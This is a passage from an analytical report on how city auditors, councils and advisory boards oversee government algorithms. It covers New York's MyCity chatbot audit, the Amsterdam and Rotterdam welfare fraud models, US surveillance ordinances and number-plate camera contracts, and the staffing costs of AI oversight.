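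The failures in enforcement are more relevant because they occurred inside city government. DCWP waited for complaints, but the city's helpline misrouted most of the test calls, and the department did not consult colleagues with the right expertise. An office that oversees public services could easily have the same problems. A parent whom ACS has ranked for extra review does not know about the ranking, just as a rejected applicant may not know about the hiring software. If that parent found out and called 311, the operator would need to know where to send the call.

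Employers and agencies also decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. The city has less excuse for not checking those decisions at its own agencies than at private companies.

DCWP has no stake in a bank's hiring software and can fine the bank without embarrassing the mayor. Oversight of public services is harder in this respect, because a city office that criticises another city agency's system may harm the administration that employs them both.

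### MyCity and its chatbot

MyCity was Mayor Eric Adams's plan for a single website where New Yorkers could find and apply for city services. The city's technology office began work on it in 2022. The city charter lets the comptroller audit agencies. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) assessed whether the site had made services easier to access and allowed the city to track agencies' performance.

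By October 2025 the office had spent more than $100 million on MyCity, through over 120 agreements with about 50 vendors, and it planned to spend another $81 million. Residents still could not apply for all benefits through one form, and the benefits section sent them to a website that had existed since 2006. One vendor had received $2.5 million to plan the project, but after many months of requests the office could not show the auditors a roadmap, detailed plans or cost estimates from that vendor.

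The chatbot was a small part of this. It opened in September 2023 to answer questions about running a business. In March 2024 The Markup reported that the chatbot told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and told landlords they could refuse tenants who paid with housing vouchers. Both are illegal in New York. From March 2025 the chatbot also covered general city services.

The auditors tested the chatbot with questions a resident might ask. When they asked about putting out a restaurant's rubbish, it replied that it had no information. They asked again in the same words and got a detailed answer. It failed on a question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" but answered one about a "5 year old kid", and writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result. The auditors pointed out that this could put people with learning disabilities or limited English at a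 disadvantage.

A failure to answer is less dangerous than the illegal advice the chatbot gave in 2024, because the user knows to look elsewhere. But the technology office's own records suggest that such failures were common. Its staff had analysed 48 questions that the chatbot should have handled, and 23 had gone unanswered, including one about who the mayor was.

The office and the auditors disagreed about how often the chatbot went wrong. The office reported accuracy above 95 per cent and negative feedback of about 2.25 per cent. The auditors recalculated the August 2025 accuracy from the number of questions asked and got weekly rates between 84.8 and 92.7 per cent. On feedback, they put the dissatisfied share at 71 per cent.

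The two feedback figures come from almost the same data. In July and August 2025, people asked a little over 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the responses, 50 of them negatively. The auditors' figure of 71 per cent is 50 divided by 70. It covers only people who gave a rating, and annoyed users may be more likely to do that. The office's method divides 50 by all 2,200 questions, which gives about 2.3 per cent but treats everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. Neither figure is an error rate, which would require checking a random sample of answers against the city's rules.

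The technology office disagreed with all seven of the audit's recommendations. One was to conduct structured tests designed to make the chatbot fail. The office said it already did this and supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 test. It had no plans to take the chatbot out of its trial phase, in which a disclaimer warned that answers might be wrong.

Mamdani took office as mayor two days after the audit came out. In late January 2026 he said the city would shut down the chatbot to save money. He called it unusable and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The audit may have made that decision easier, but nobody can separate its effect from those of a budget shortfall, nearly two years of bad press and a change of mayor. Closing the chatbot also went further than the auditors' advice, which was to test it better.

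The same audit suggests that much simpler software might have helped more people. MyCity had received 140,760 childcare applications by October 2025, and 46 per cent came from families who did not qualify. The site did not warn applicants when a child's age or the family's income seemed to rule them out. The office argued that state law leaves eligibility decisions to social services agencies, and the auditors replied that warning applicants would not amount to deciding their eligibility.

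### Rotterdam's review of its own algorithms

The city council appoints the members of the Rotterdam Court of Audit, which chooses its own subjects and has a legal right to the municipality's documents. In April 2021 it published *Gekleurde technologie* ("Coloured technology"), a review of how the city developed and used algorithms.

The court found too little coordination between the people who built the algorithms and the people who used them. When the two groups don't coordinate, each can assume that the other has dealt with the ethical questions. A developer may expect caseworkers to correct a doubtful score, while the caseworkers trust the score because an expert produced it. The court also criticised the city for not evaluating whether its algorithms did better than the staff they replaced. Without that comparison, a city cannot tell whether a flawed algorithm is worse than the staff.

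The court paid particular attention to a model that scored welfare recipients to decide whose benefits the city should re-examine. It warned that some of the data, such as language skills, could lead to biased results. A model that contains no information on nationality can still pick out migrants if it penalises people who speak little Dutch, much as a family's neighbourhood can stand in for race in New York's child-welfare model. The court based its warning on the kind of data the model used, so it identified a risk of bias but did not measure the size of any bias.

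Rotterdam stopped using the welfare model later in 2021. It is less clear that the city became more open, since it later failed to release the documents about its algorithms that Bits of Freedom had requested.

### Independence, access and follow-up

The auditors' independence mattered most where an agency was judging its own work. The technology office's weekly report on the chatbot for August 2025 recorded no inconsistent answers, but the auditors found one by asking the same question twice. The office advises the rest of the city on AI, so its reputation gave it a reason to make its own product look good.

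An auditor who is independent of an agency can still have political interests. Brad Lander, the city comptroller who published the MyCity audit, had run for mayor earlier that year and was a frequent critic of Adams. Adams's supporters could reasonably suspect a political motive, but the findings were harder to dismiss because the audit quoted the question auditors had asked the chatbot, and anyone could have asked it too.

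Much of the best evidence was available without special legal access. A non-profit could have called 311, questioned the chatbot or reread the 32 published bias audits, and a small grant from a council member might have paid for the work. Auditors needed legal access to learn that the city had dropped seven tools from its list, or that the police had no accuracy standard. Even with that access, the comptroller's staff asked for MyCity's planning documents for months and could not establish whether they had ever existed.

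Follow-up was the weakest part. The state comptroller checked again in 2026 and reported publicly that much of the work on the 2023 recommendations was unfinished, but by then risk assessments had been left voluntary for three and a half years, which is a long time. The city comptroller has an online tracker of recommendations, which agencies update themselves. The office also promises periodic checks, which matter more than self-reported updates.

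Two of the three New York audits came from the state. DiNapoli's office has the advantage of not depending on the mayor or the council for money or appointments. A state auditor can also spread the cost of specialist staff over many local governments, including towns that could not afford their own. The state does not manage AI any better itself, though. In 2025, DiNapoli's office reached similar conclusions about the state's own agencies, according to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*.

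Local politicians can make good use of such audits. Council Member Gutiérrez based a 2024 question about the buildings department on the state's audit. But the council could not have ordered that audit, because the state comptroller decides what to examine in the city and when to come back. A council that wants a particular system checked this year therefore needs its own auditor.

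## Cases in which local bodies tried to stop or change a system

Auditors can criticise a city's AI system, but only someone with authority over the agency using it can shut it down. In March 2022 a body of welfare recipients and their advocates asked Amsterdam to abandon a model for screening benefit applications. The city still tested the model on live applications, and the politician in charge stopped it 20 months after the request because the results were poor. Some American city councils can reject a system before the police start using it, but Oakland and San Diego have approved cameras that their own advisory boards did not support.

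### What Amsterdam wanted from Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reviews the application and passes it to investigators if it looks suspicious. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit the home unannounced, and the applicant may wait longer for money. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city official's figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The article came from an investigation by the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

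Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworkers' first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases. Pulitzer Center's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that it also wanted to keep residents out of debt, because people who receive too much have to pay it back. In one document, the city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

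Smart Check used 15 variables, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose a type of model whose predictions staff can trace back to individual variables. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators, according to Lighthouse Reports' methodology, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

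The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A model trained on such data will tend to flag too many applications unless someone raises the cut-off.

### The bias tests and the correction

Different measures of whether a model treats two groups equally can give opposite results. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first version of Smart Check.

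| Measure | Dutch nationals | Non-Dutch nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants in the first three rows and against Dutch applicants in the last. This can happen because the "investigation worthy" label was less common among the Dutch applications than among the others (about 47 against 60 per cent, judging by the figures). With that gap, an imperfect model can't equalise all four measures at once. The labels may also be unfair, since they came from earlier investigators and the city admitted that labelling was partly subjective.

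Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators re-examined the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. On the city's measure, people without Dutch nationality were 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14 per cent more likely than women.

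The city also ran the test on its caseworkers, which governments rarely do. Their mistakes fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data. They gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one among cases that had deserved investigation, and did the reverse among cases that had not. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the data the model learned from. The gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

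The correction unintentionally caused a substantial increase in the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and between full-time parents and other applicants, in the share of flags that were wrong. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women. The city could have tested for that combination, but as more characteristics are combined, the number of groups to test grows quickly and each group includes fewer people.

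### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The results were biased again, this time in the opposite direction, with women 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged and Dutch nationals more likely than others. Lighthouse Reports found that applicants with children were also more likely to be wrongly flagged, which the city had not checked. The model sent more people to investigators than the old method had, and was hardly any better at picking the right ones.

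The account on the city's own research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, is more positive. It says the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' figures deserve more weight than this one-line summary because they are based on tables the city supplied. But neither comparison with caseworkers is very reliable, because the model replaced their screening during the pilot and the city had no caseworker results from the same months.

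"Inconclusive" is a reasonable description of the gap between men and women. If, for example, half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, a rate 22 per cent higher for women would mean about 98 women and 80 men were wrongly flagged. That difference is about 1.4 standard errors, so chance could fairly easily produce it. A longer pilot would have settled the question, but it would have caused more needless investigations if the bias was real.

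Lighthouse Reports thought the cut-off score was too low, which the city could easily have fixed. The return of the bias was harder to explain. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model.

### Resident opposition and poor results

City staff presented Smart Check in the autumn of 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. The council was still not persuaded after two more meetings, and in March 2022 it told the city to stop. It argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data to find them was disproportionate. It also thought that using variables such as year of birth was discriminatory, and that the city was running algorithms on residents' data without democratic control.

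In response to the Participation Council's letter, the developers removed age and some other variables, then continued their work. The council had only the power to advise (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2015), so Amsterdam could legally ignore the rest of the letter.

The elected city council had less influence at this stage than the residents. Its members heard about the project in March 2023, after years of work and shortly before the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, said that the council was "being informed", which is the third of eight rungs on Arnstein's ladder of participation.

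In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs (a member of the city's executive), ended the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The council discussed the evaluation in committee, held a technical session at the request of two parties, and agreed with his decision on 17 April 2024.

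The residents' opposition alone did not end Smart Check in March 2022. The city corrected the model and tested it on real people. De Koning recalled that the team could continue because the reweighted model was fair. Without the pilot's poor results, therefore, the city would probably have continued the project despite the residents' objections.

The bad results alone may not have been enough to end the project, since staff wanted more time and an alderman without critics might have granted it. De Zwart had also written to the city and its council in early November, a few weeks before the announcement, recommending that the project end. The opposition probably made it harder for Groot Wassink to continue after a bad result, but the opposition and the result reached him at about the same time, and nobody can measure their separate effects. The residents' influence on the choice of variables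 is much clearer.

The city estimated that it had spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. Staff from several teams had worked on the project, so the true cost is uncertain. IJmker asked whether the money could have paid for people to contact residents in person.

### What came after Smart Check

The decision seems to have lasted. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, told reporters in March 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. But stopping the model returned the evaluations to caseworkers, and the council had figures showing that their mistakes were biased too, so the old method also needed correcting. By June 2025, the city had postponed its promised report on human bias several times.

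The public record of the decision is poor. The Dutch Algorithm Register's entry for the model, *Researchworthiness*, lists it as out of use but does not explain why. The city last edited the entry in September 2025, almost two years after the pilot, and left in the claims that the model treats groups more equally and selects cases better than staff do. A resident who read only the register might conclude that the model worked well.

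The city abolished the Participation Council on 24 January, soon after the pilot, stating that an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The explanation does not mention Smart Check, and there is no evidence that the two decisions were connected. For a year, the city consulted interest groups without a formal board.

Its successor has six to twelve members, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025). The city executive appoints them and must expressly consider their advice, but only if it arrives on time, normally within six weeks. City staff explain policy to the members and draft documents according to their wishes. Nobody who sat on the old council may join the new one. The city wants to give other people a turn, but the rule also excludes the residents who spent months learning how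 Smart Check worked.

### Rotterdam's model and who deserves credit for stopping it

Rotterdam used its welfare model for about four years before suspending it. The consultancy Accenture built the first version, and from 2017 the city used the scores to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. It called in about the 1,000 highest-ranked people each year on average, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023).

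The first public warning came from the city's Court of Audit in April 2021. Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie* describes a risk of bias and notes that people could not properly see what part the algorithm had played in their selection. Four days after the report came out, the trade union FNV and the civil-rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) urged the council to halt the profiling until it was clear whether the practice was lawful. The city executive accepted all six of the auditors' recommendations, which concerned responsibility, transparency and fairness. Even so, the alderman for welfare insisted that year that the model had no bias.

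The city's executive suspended the model in late 2021, after outside criticism. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an investigation by Lighthouse Reports and WIRED, links the suspension to a critical external review commissioned by the Dutch government. The Court of Audit's report fits the timing, but the city council had appointed that body, so it is unclear whether this was the same review.

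Some later accounts credit journalists with ending Rotterdam's use of the algorithm. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) states that the city discontinued it in 2023 after the Lighthouse Reports investigation, although a table in the same paper has its service ending in 2021. In *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023), the city's executive told a council member that the algorithm was last used in 2021. The investigation came out in March 2023, so it cannot have caused the suspension.

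The story may have helped to end work on the replacement model, though. Rotterdam was still developing the new model when the story appeared, and had paused the work by September 2023. According to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, it did so because staff could not rule out that variables such as language skills were linked to origin. The entry, last edited in July 2024, still lists the model as out of use. A planning document from the city had left the decision on whether to use a new algorithm to the alderman and the official in charge of the process. The council could ask questions, and it asked the Court of Audit to review the city's algorithms a second time. Gemeente.nu described the second review as considerably milder than the first.

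The journalists had the model itself, and found more than the auditors could infer from a list of variables:

- The model put parents in the high-risk group a little more than twice as often as people without children. People who had not passed a Dutch language requirement were almost twice as likely to be in it as those who had.
- Of the 315 variables, 54 recorded caseworkers' subjective judgements. The model treated a comment as present or absent, so praise and criticism in the same field had the same effect on the score.
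- The training data included 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. Youth nevertheless raised the score more than any other characteristic.
- By some of the city's own measures, the model did little better than picking people at random.

These results show that the model flagged some groups far more often, but not how often it was wrong about each group, because Rotterdam refused to release the data needed to find out. In Amsterdam, the reporters had error data for each group. The evidence of unequal treatment in Rotterdam is still strong, because a model that performs barely better than chance provides little justification for selecting so many parents and migrants.

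### How surveillance ordinances work

Neither Dutch council had a vote before its city began to use a model. In more than 20 American cities and counties, a surveillance ordinance gives elected members that vote for one class of technology. The details differ, but a proposal in Seattle, Oakland or San Diego goes through much the same steps:

1. A department wants a tool, and someone decides whether it counts as surveillance technology under the ordinance.
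2. The department writes a report on what the tool does, what data it collects, what it costs and how it could affect civil liberties. It also proposes rules for using it.
3. Residents comment, and an advisory board reviews the documents.
4. The elected council approves, amends or rejects the proposal.
5. If the council approves, the city publishes regular reviews of how the department has used the tool.

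Seattle's council passed its current ordinance in 2017 and amended it in 2018 to add a working group of residents to assess the effects on privacy and civil liberties. The city auditor and the police inspector general conduct later reviews. Oakland's 2018 ordinance requires the council to decide that the benefits outweigh the costs and that no less intrusive alternative would work as well. Residents can sue if the city violates it.

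Of the five powers, such an ordinance gives a council knowledge of a system, the right to set terms for its use and the right to refuse it. It also provides for checks on the system, though the department usually supplies the information for them. It may not provide money for experts.

Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft studied Seattle's process for reviewing surveillance technologies in 2019 and found that city employees sometimes failed to recognise that a technology relied on algorithms or machine learning. The council could still vote on these technologies because they were already going through the process. But a report that describes a number-plate reader as a camera will probably omit its error rate, and council members would have to know enough to ask for it. The researchers recommended more precise legal definitions, and risk assessments that identify a system's algorithmic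 parts.

The ordinances also don't cover AI that isn't surveillance. A model like Smart Check, which scores data that applicants have already submitted, might fall outside their definition of surveillance.

### When councils follow their boards and when they overrule them

Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission has had some clear successes. The city council banned the city's use of facial recognition in 2019 with the commission's support, and later extended the ban to predictive policing, software that forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them. But few Oakland officials were eager to defend either technology.

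In 2016, San Diego's city council approved thousands of energy-saving streetlights, and some members later said they had not known about the cameras inside. Police began to use the footage in 2018, and the mayor had the cameras switched off in 2020 after protests. Campaigners then won a surveillance ordinance, which the council adopted in its final form in 2022, along with a Privacy Advisory Board.

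The next year the police proposed 500 new streetlight cameras with number-plate readers. The board voted against the plan, but the new process gave it no veto, and the council approved the plan by a large majority. The shutdown had lasted about three years. The new process still made a difference, because this time council members and residents knew what they were getting and the police had to accept written rules.

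In early 2024 the council also loosened the ordinance. It narrowed the definition of surveillance technology and gave departments more time to submit the many systems they already used. The city had a practical argument for the change, since the original wording covered so much equipment that reviews had fallen far behind. The narrower law could let the board study the riskiest systems properly, or it could let departments leave them out, depending on what the new definition covers.

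### Number-plate cameras in 2025 and 2026

Networked number-plate cameras became the largest test of these powers. The cameras photograph passing cars, and software reads the plates and stores the time and place. The main supplier, Flock Safety, lets police forces search one another's records. After the news site 404 Media reported in May 2025 that local police had run searches for federal immigration officers, many councils reconsidered their contracts.

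| City | Decision | What prompted the dispute | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | Council unanimously rejected a contract extension, May 2025 | Fears about immigration enforcement | The mayor kept the cameras running without a council vote |
| Austin | City let its programme end, June 2025 | Public opposition and an audit of police searches | The cameras stopped at the end of the month |
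| Evanston, Illinois | City ended its contract, August 2025 | A state review found that federal border officers had access to Illinois data | The company put cameras back up, and the city ordered it to remove them |
| Cambridge, Massachusetts | Council voted for a pause, October 2025 | Privacy concerns | The city ended the contract in December, after the company had installed two cameras without permission |
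| Oakland | Council approved a new contract, December 2025 | The privacy commission had declined to support it | The cameras stayed, with added limits on sharing data |
| San Diego | Council voted to keep its cameras, December 2025 | Campaigners asked it to end the programme | The cameras stayed |
| Santa Cruz, California | Council voted to end its contract, January 2026 | Agencies outside California had been able to search local data | The city became one of the first in the state to cancel |

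Two of the three cities with the most elaborate surveillance ordinances, Oakland and San Diego, kept their cameras. Both councils voted in public after a long debate, and a council may decide that preventing car thefts and shootings matters more than privacy, so the votes don't mean that the ordinances failed. Vendors' lobbying may also have influenced the councils. But a city can evidently cancel a contract without having an advisory board, and may keep a contract that its board opposes.

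Control over the contract seems to matter more. Denver's council could refuse a large extension, but the mayor could arrange a smaller one without its approval. To prevent this, a council would have to require a vote on every surveillance contract, whatever its price, as a well-drafted ordinance does.

Officials in Evanston and Cambridge noticed equipment that should not have been there, which shows why someone has to check after a decision to stop or change a system. A camera on a pole is easy to find, but it would be much harder to discover that a vendor had left a software feature switched on. In several places, the disputed access came from a setting in the search system, which residents and council members could not see from the street.

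Cancelling one supplier's contract also doesn't end the practice permanently, because the police can propose another company's cameras and a future council can approve them, as San Diego's council did with its streetlights.

### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Most of these cases are known because somebody made them public, and they differ from cases that were not made public. Lighthouse Reports sent more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries. Rotterdam became its main example because, of the dozens of cities it had contacted, only Rotterdam would share its code. When Amsterdam later received a similar request, it complied immediately. The two best-documented welfare models in Europe therefore come from unusually open cities, and models in more secretive cities may be worse.

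Publicity can also exaggerate how often councils reject a system. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 councils vote on their number-plate cameras, and 90 renew and ten cancel. If reporters cover nine cancellations and nine renewals, half of the published cases will be cancellations, although the true share is one in ten. Such uneven coverage is likely because councils often approve renewals in a batch of routine contracts.

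Local oversight can succeed without leaving a public record. A police chief who expects a privacy board to object may never submit a proposal, and a developer may drop a variable after talking with residents without announcing the change. Amsterdam published an account of how residents' advice led it to remove variables from Smart Check, but researchers would find little evidence of such a change in a city that didn't record it.

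A better sample would start from a list that does not depend on news coverage. Amsterdam's register had ten entries for discontinued systems in September 2025. A researcher could ask the city who ended each one, why, and what replaced it, and ask the same questions about a random selection of the systems still in use. Council minutes and contract records would show the camera renewals that nobody reported.

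## Surveys and staffing data on expertise, money and public interest

A survey of hundreds of American local governments found that only about one in ten had staff guiding their use of AI in 2024, and about one in twenty had a budget line for it. Most of these places are far less well known than New York or Amsterdam. New York has since budgeted for six people to oversee its agencies' tools. On plausible assumptions, they could examine about a quarter of those tools in a year.

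### Staff, policies and budgets

The International City/County Management Association (ICMA) represents the professional managers who run many American cities and counties. It surveyed local governments in April and May 2024 and received 635 responses, mostly from chief administrators, according to ICMA's *Artificial Intelligence in Local Government*. About 41 per cent came from places with 5,000 to 24,999 residents. The managers reported these actions on AI:

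| Action | Share of local governments |
|---|---|
| Hired or appointed staff to guide AI | 10.3% |
| Adopted an organisation-wide policy or strategy | 9.0% |
| Appointed a committee or task force | 6.0% |
| Included a budget line for AI | 5.5% |
| Trained staff across the organisation | 4.5% |
| Passed a resolution in the elected body | 0.6% |
| None of the actions listed | 69.0% |

The 0.6 per cent is about four of the 619 governments that answered the question, so elected councils had hardly begun to act. The budget lines were for implementing or using AI and may have included no money for examining it.

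ICMA published no response rate. If managers interested in AI were more likely to answer, the true shares would be lower. A shorter ICMA summary puts the share with a policy at 3 per cent, but the full tables are probably more reliable, and the share is small either way.

Asked about barriers to adopting AI, 77 per cent of managers chose a lack of awareness or understanding, 53 per cent a shortage of trained staff, and only 10 per cent a lack of support from elected officials. A council that wanted to oversee AI would therefore often find that its own managers knew little about it.

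About half of the managers said their government was not using AI for any of the purposes listed, but they may have underestimated its use. According to MissionSquare Research Institute, 46 per cent of 2,000 state and local employees surveyed said they used AI tools in their work (Young, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in the Workforce*). That survey is a year newer and includes state employees, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But *What Municipalities Really Want* (Croce and Siddiki) also found that many municipal governments in New York State already used consumer AI tools, although its sample was only 52 leaders, a large share of them from rural towns and villages.

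Recent American figures are scarcer than they seem. *How NLC's AI & Emerging Tech Forum Is Advancing Responsible AI* (Jordan 2026), written for the National League of Cities in May 2026, reports that 10 per cent of local governments had assigned staff to AI and 9 per cent had formal policies, which matches ICMA's figures from 2024. It also reports that 96 per cent of mayors were interested in using AI. That figure probably comes from a 2023 survey described in Bloomberg Philanthropies' *Mayors are interested in generative AI, but adoption rates remain low*, in which 96 per cent of city staff expressed interest, compared with 78 per cent of the 80 mayors who took part. More cities have probably hired staff and written policies since 2024, but these figures can't show how many.

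The League's *State of the Cities 2026* (Montes Diaz, 2026) draws on 60 mayors' speeches and more than 170 survey responses from elected officials, over half of them from places with fewer than 10,000 people. Economic development, infrastructure, public safety and health, housing and budgets took up 93 per cent of the speaking time. AI came up mainly as a reason to train workers and a way to process permits. In the survey, 35 per cent of officials said their federal funds had fallen in the past year. Small towns with shrinking budgets are unlikely to put hiring an AI auditor ahead of repairing infrastructure.

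English councils seem to be further ahead. Of those that answered a survey between December 2024 and February 2025, 95 per cent were using or exploring AI, and 41 per cent managed its risks with a specific AI policy, according to the Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025). However, only a third of councils answered, so the true share with a policy could be anywhere from roughly 14 per cent, if none of the others had one, to roughly 80 per cent, if all of them did.

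Of the English councils buying AI from outside suppliers, 58 per cent said that knowing how to evaluate products was a moderate or great barrier. This affects oversight, because a council that can't evaluate a product before buying it will also struggle to tell whether it works afterwards. The most common barriers to using AI at all were lack of funding (62 per cent) and lack of staff skills (56 per cent).

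Larger councils have similar problems. Government Technology's *Seven in ten councils say funding prevents AI deployment* reports a County Councils Network survey in which 85 per cent of the large English councils that responded were using AI, but staff capacity, funding and training held them back. *AI Readiness of UK LAs 2025*, a study of 208 British councils, found that size alone did not reliably predict how ready a council was for AI. Several small councils did better than expected and some well-funded ones did worse, which the researchers attributed to factors such as leadership and data quality. The study measured readiness to adopt AI, though, and a council that is ready to adopt it may still be poor at examining it.

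CLOSUP's *Michigan local leaders report significant increases in police surveillance technology use* (2025) describes a survey of all 1,856 general-purpose local governments in the state. MITechNews' *Michigan Officials Warry Of AI Or Other Predictive Policing Tools* (2025) reports that in spring 2024 most officials were unsure how accurate automated assessments of public-safety risks were, while sheriffs and police chiefs tended to view them more favourably. The police may be more favourable because they know the tools better or because they want to use them. Either way, a council that is unsure about accuracy will often have to rely on the department asking for the tool.

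### How much six people could examine in New York

New York's budget for fiscal year 2027 includes $1.4 million for six employees of the new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, or about $233,000 per post, according to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026). The technology office's preliminary budget for fiscal year 2026 had $176.9 million for 1,545 posts, or about $114,500 each, according to citymeetings.nyc's *OTI budget overview for fiscal year 2026* (2025). The new posts may be more senior, or the $1.4 million may also cover non-salary costs.

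How much the office could do depends on how long an assessment takes. The estimate below rests on these assumptions:

- The city fills all six posts and spends the full $1.4 million each year.
- The director and one colleague handle standards, complaints and the public list, which leaves four people to assess tools.
- Each assessor has 44 working weeks a year after holidays, sick leave and training.
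- A full assessment takes one person eight weeks.

Together, the assessors then have 4 × 44 = 176 working weeks a year, enough to assess 22 tools, or 26 per cent of the 86 that agencies reported for 2025. The office would cost about 16 cents a year for each of the 8.6 million residents mentioned in the *Testimony of New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin*, or about $11 of every $1 million in the city budget.

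The office can examine 44 tools a year, or 51 per cent, if each assessment takes four weeks, but only 11, or 13 per cent, if each takes 16 weeks. Assessing a chatbot might take four weeks, but assessing the model that ranks child-welfare investigations could easily take 16, because an assessor would have to obtain confidential records and compare errors across groups of families.

Salaries matter almost as much. At the technology office's average salary of $114,500, the same money would pay for 12 people. If ten of them assessed tools, spending eight weeks on each tool, they could examine 55 a year, or 64 per cent. But the city might struggle to hire good auditors at that salary, since technology companies compete for the same people.

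At 22 assessments a year, the office could not keep up even with yearly increases the size of 2025's. It could instead spend one week screening each of the 86 tools and use the remaining 90 weeks for 11 full assessments. Every tool would get some attention, and the riskiest would get a full assessment about once every few years. This works only if a week is enough to recognise a dangerous tool.

The technology office's record suggests that the technical parts of this work take a long time. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2025) lists 27 of the plan's 37 actions as complete after two years. The completed actions include setting up a steering committee and holding listening sessions, while the ten unfinished ones include the process for assessing risks, the monitoring of tools in operation and standards for buying AI. The office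 had piloted its risk reviews on several agency projects, so the new staff should have some earlier work to build on.

New York's open data programme shows how a lack of staff can weaken a transparency law. In their *Testimony to the NYC Council for Preliminary Budget Hearing* (2026), the civic groups Reinvent Albany and BetaNYC say that the city passed the world's first open data law, but that a shortage of staff, especially developers, keeps undermining the programme. They asked the council to fund 11 full-time posts, nearly twice as many as the AI oversight office will have. Both groups have an interest in a bigger programme, but publishing data is arguably easier than auditing models.

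### The same work in a city of 100,000

Suppose a city of 100,000 people uses 12 AI tools and hires one person to oversee them, at a total cost of $150,000 a year. This person works 44 weeks a year, spending half of that time keeping the list of tools, advising on purchases and answering complaints, and the other half on assessments. All of these figures are assumptions except New York's population, tools, posts and budget.

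| | New York | City of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 6 | 1 |
| Cost per year | $1.4 million | $150,000 |
| Cost per resident | 16 cents | $1.50 |
| Weeks available for assessments | 176 | 22 |
| Full assessments per year | 22 | 2.75 |
| Tools in use | 86 | 12 |
| Share assessed per year | 26% | 23% |

The smaller city pays about nine times as much per resident to examine a similar share of its tools, as the F/N model of fixed costs predicts. At 16 cents per resident, it would have about $16,000, which would pay for less than five weeks of its reviewer's time and would not cover one assessment.

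Relying on one reviewer is also risky, because if that person leaves, oversight stops until the city finds a replacement. Few people are equally good at statistics, contract law and interviewing caseworkers, so the city would probably still have to pay for some outside expertise.

### Sharing the work

Small cities can use shared templates instead of writing every policy and contract from scratch. San José, California, launched the GovAI Coalition in 2023, and hundreds of public agencies have since joined. Its templates include an AI policy, contract terms and a fact sheet where vendors describe a system's data, performance and known limits. They could help many of the 41 per cent of managers in ICMA's survey who named a lack of policies and procedures as a barrier. The National League of Cities (2025) has also promised a handbook written with ICMA, and its forum of local officials meets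 four times a year to evaluate AI tools and uses.

Templates save legal work, but vendors fill in their own fact sheets, so someone still has to test the claims. The savings would be larger if cities also shared their test results. Suppose other cities have already assessed eight of the 12 tools in the example above, and checking each one with local data takes two weeks. The reviewer could check all eight in 16 weeks and use the remaining six weeks to complete most of one full assessment. The share of tools examined in a year would rise from about a quarter to at least two-thirds.

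The local check is necessary because cities can use the same product for different purposes. One city might use a model's score to offer families help, while another uses it to decide whom to investigate. A wrong score harms a family much more in the second city, even if the error rate is the same.

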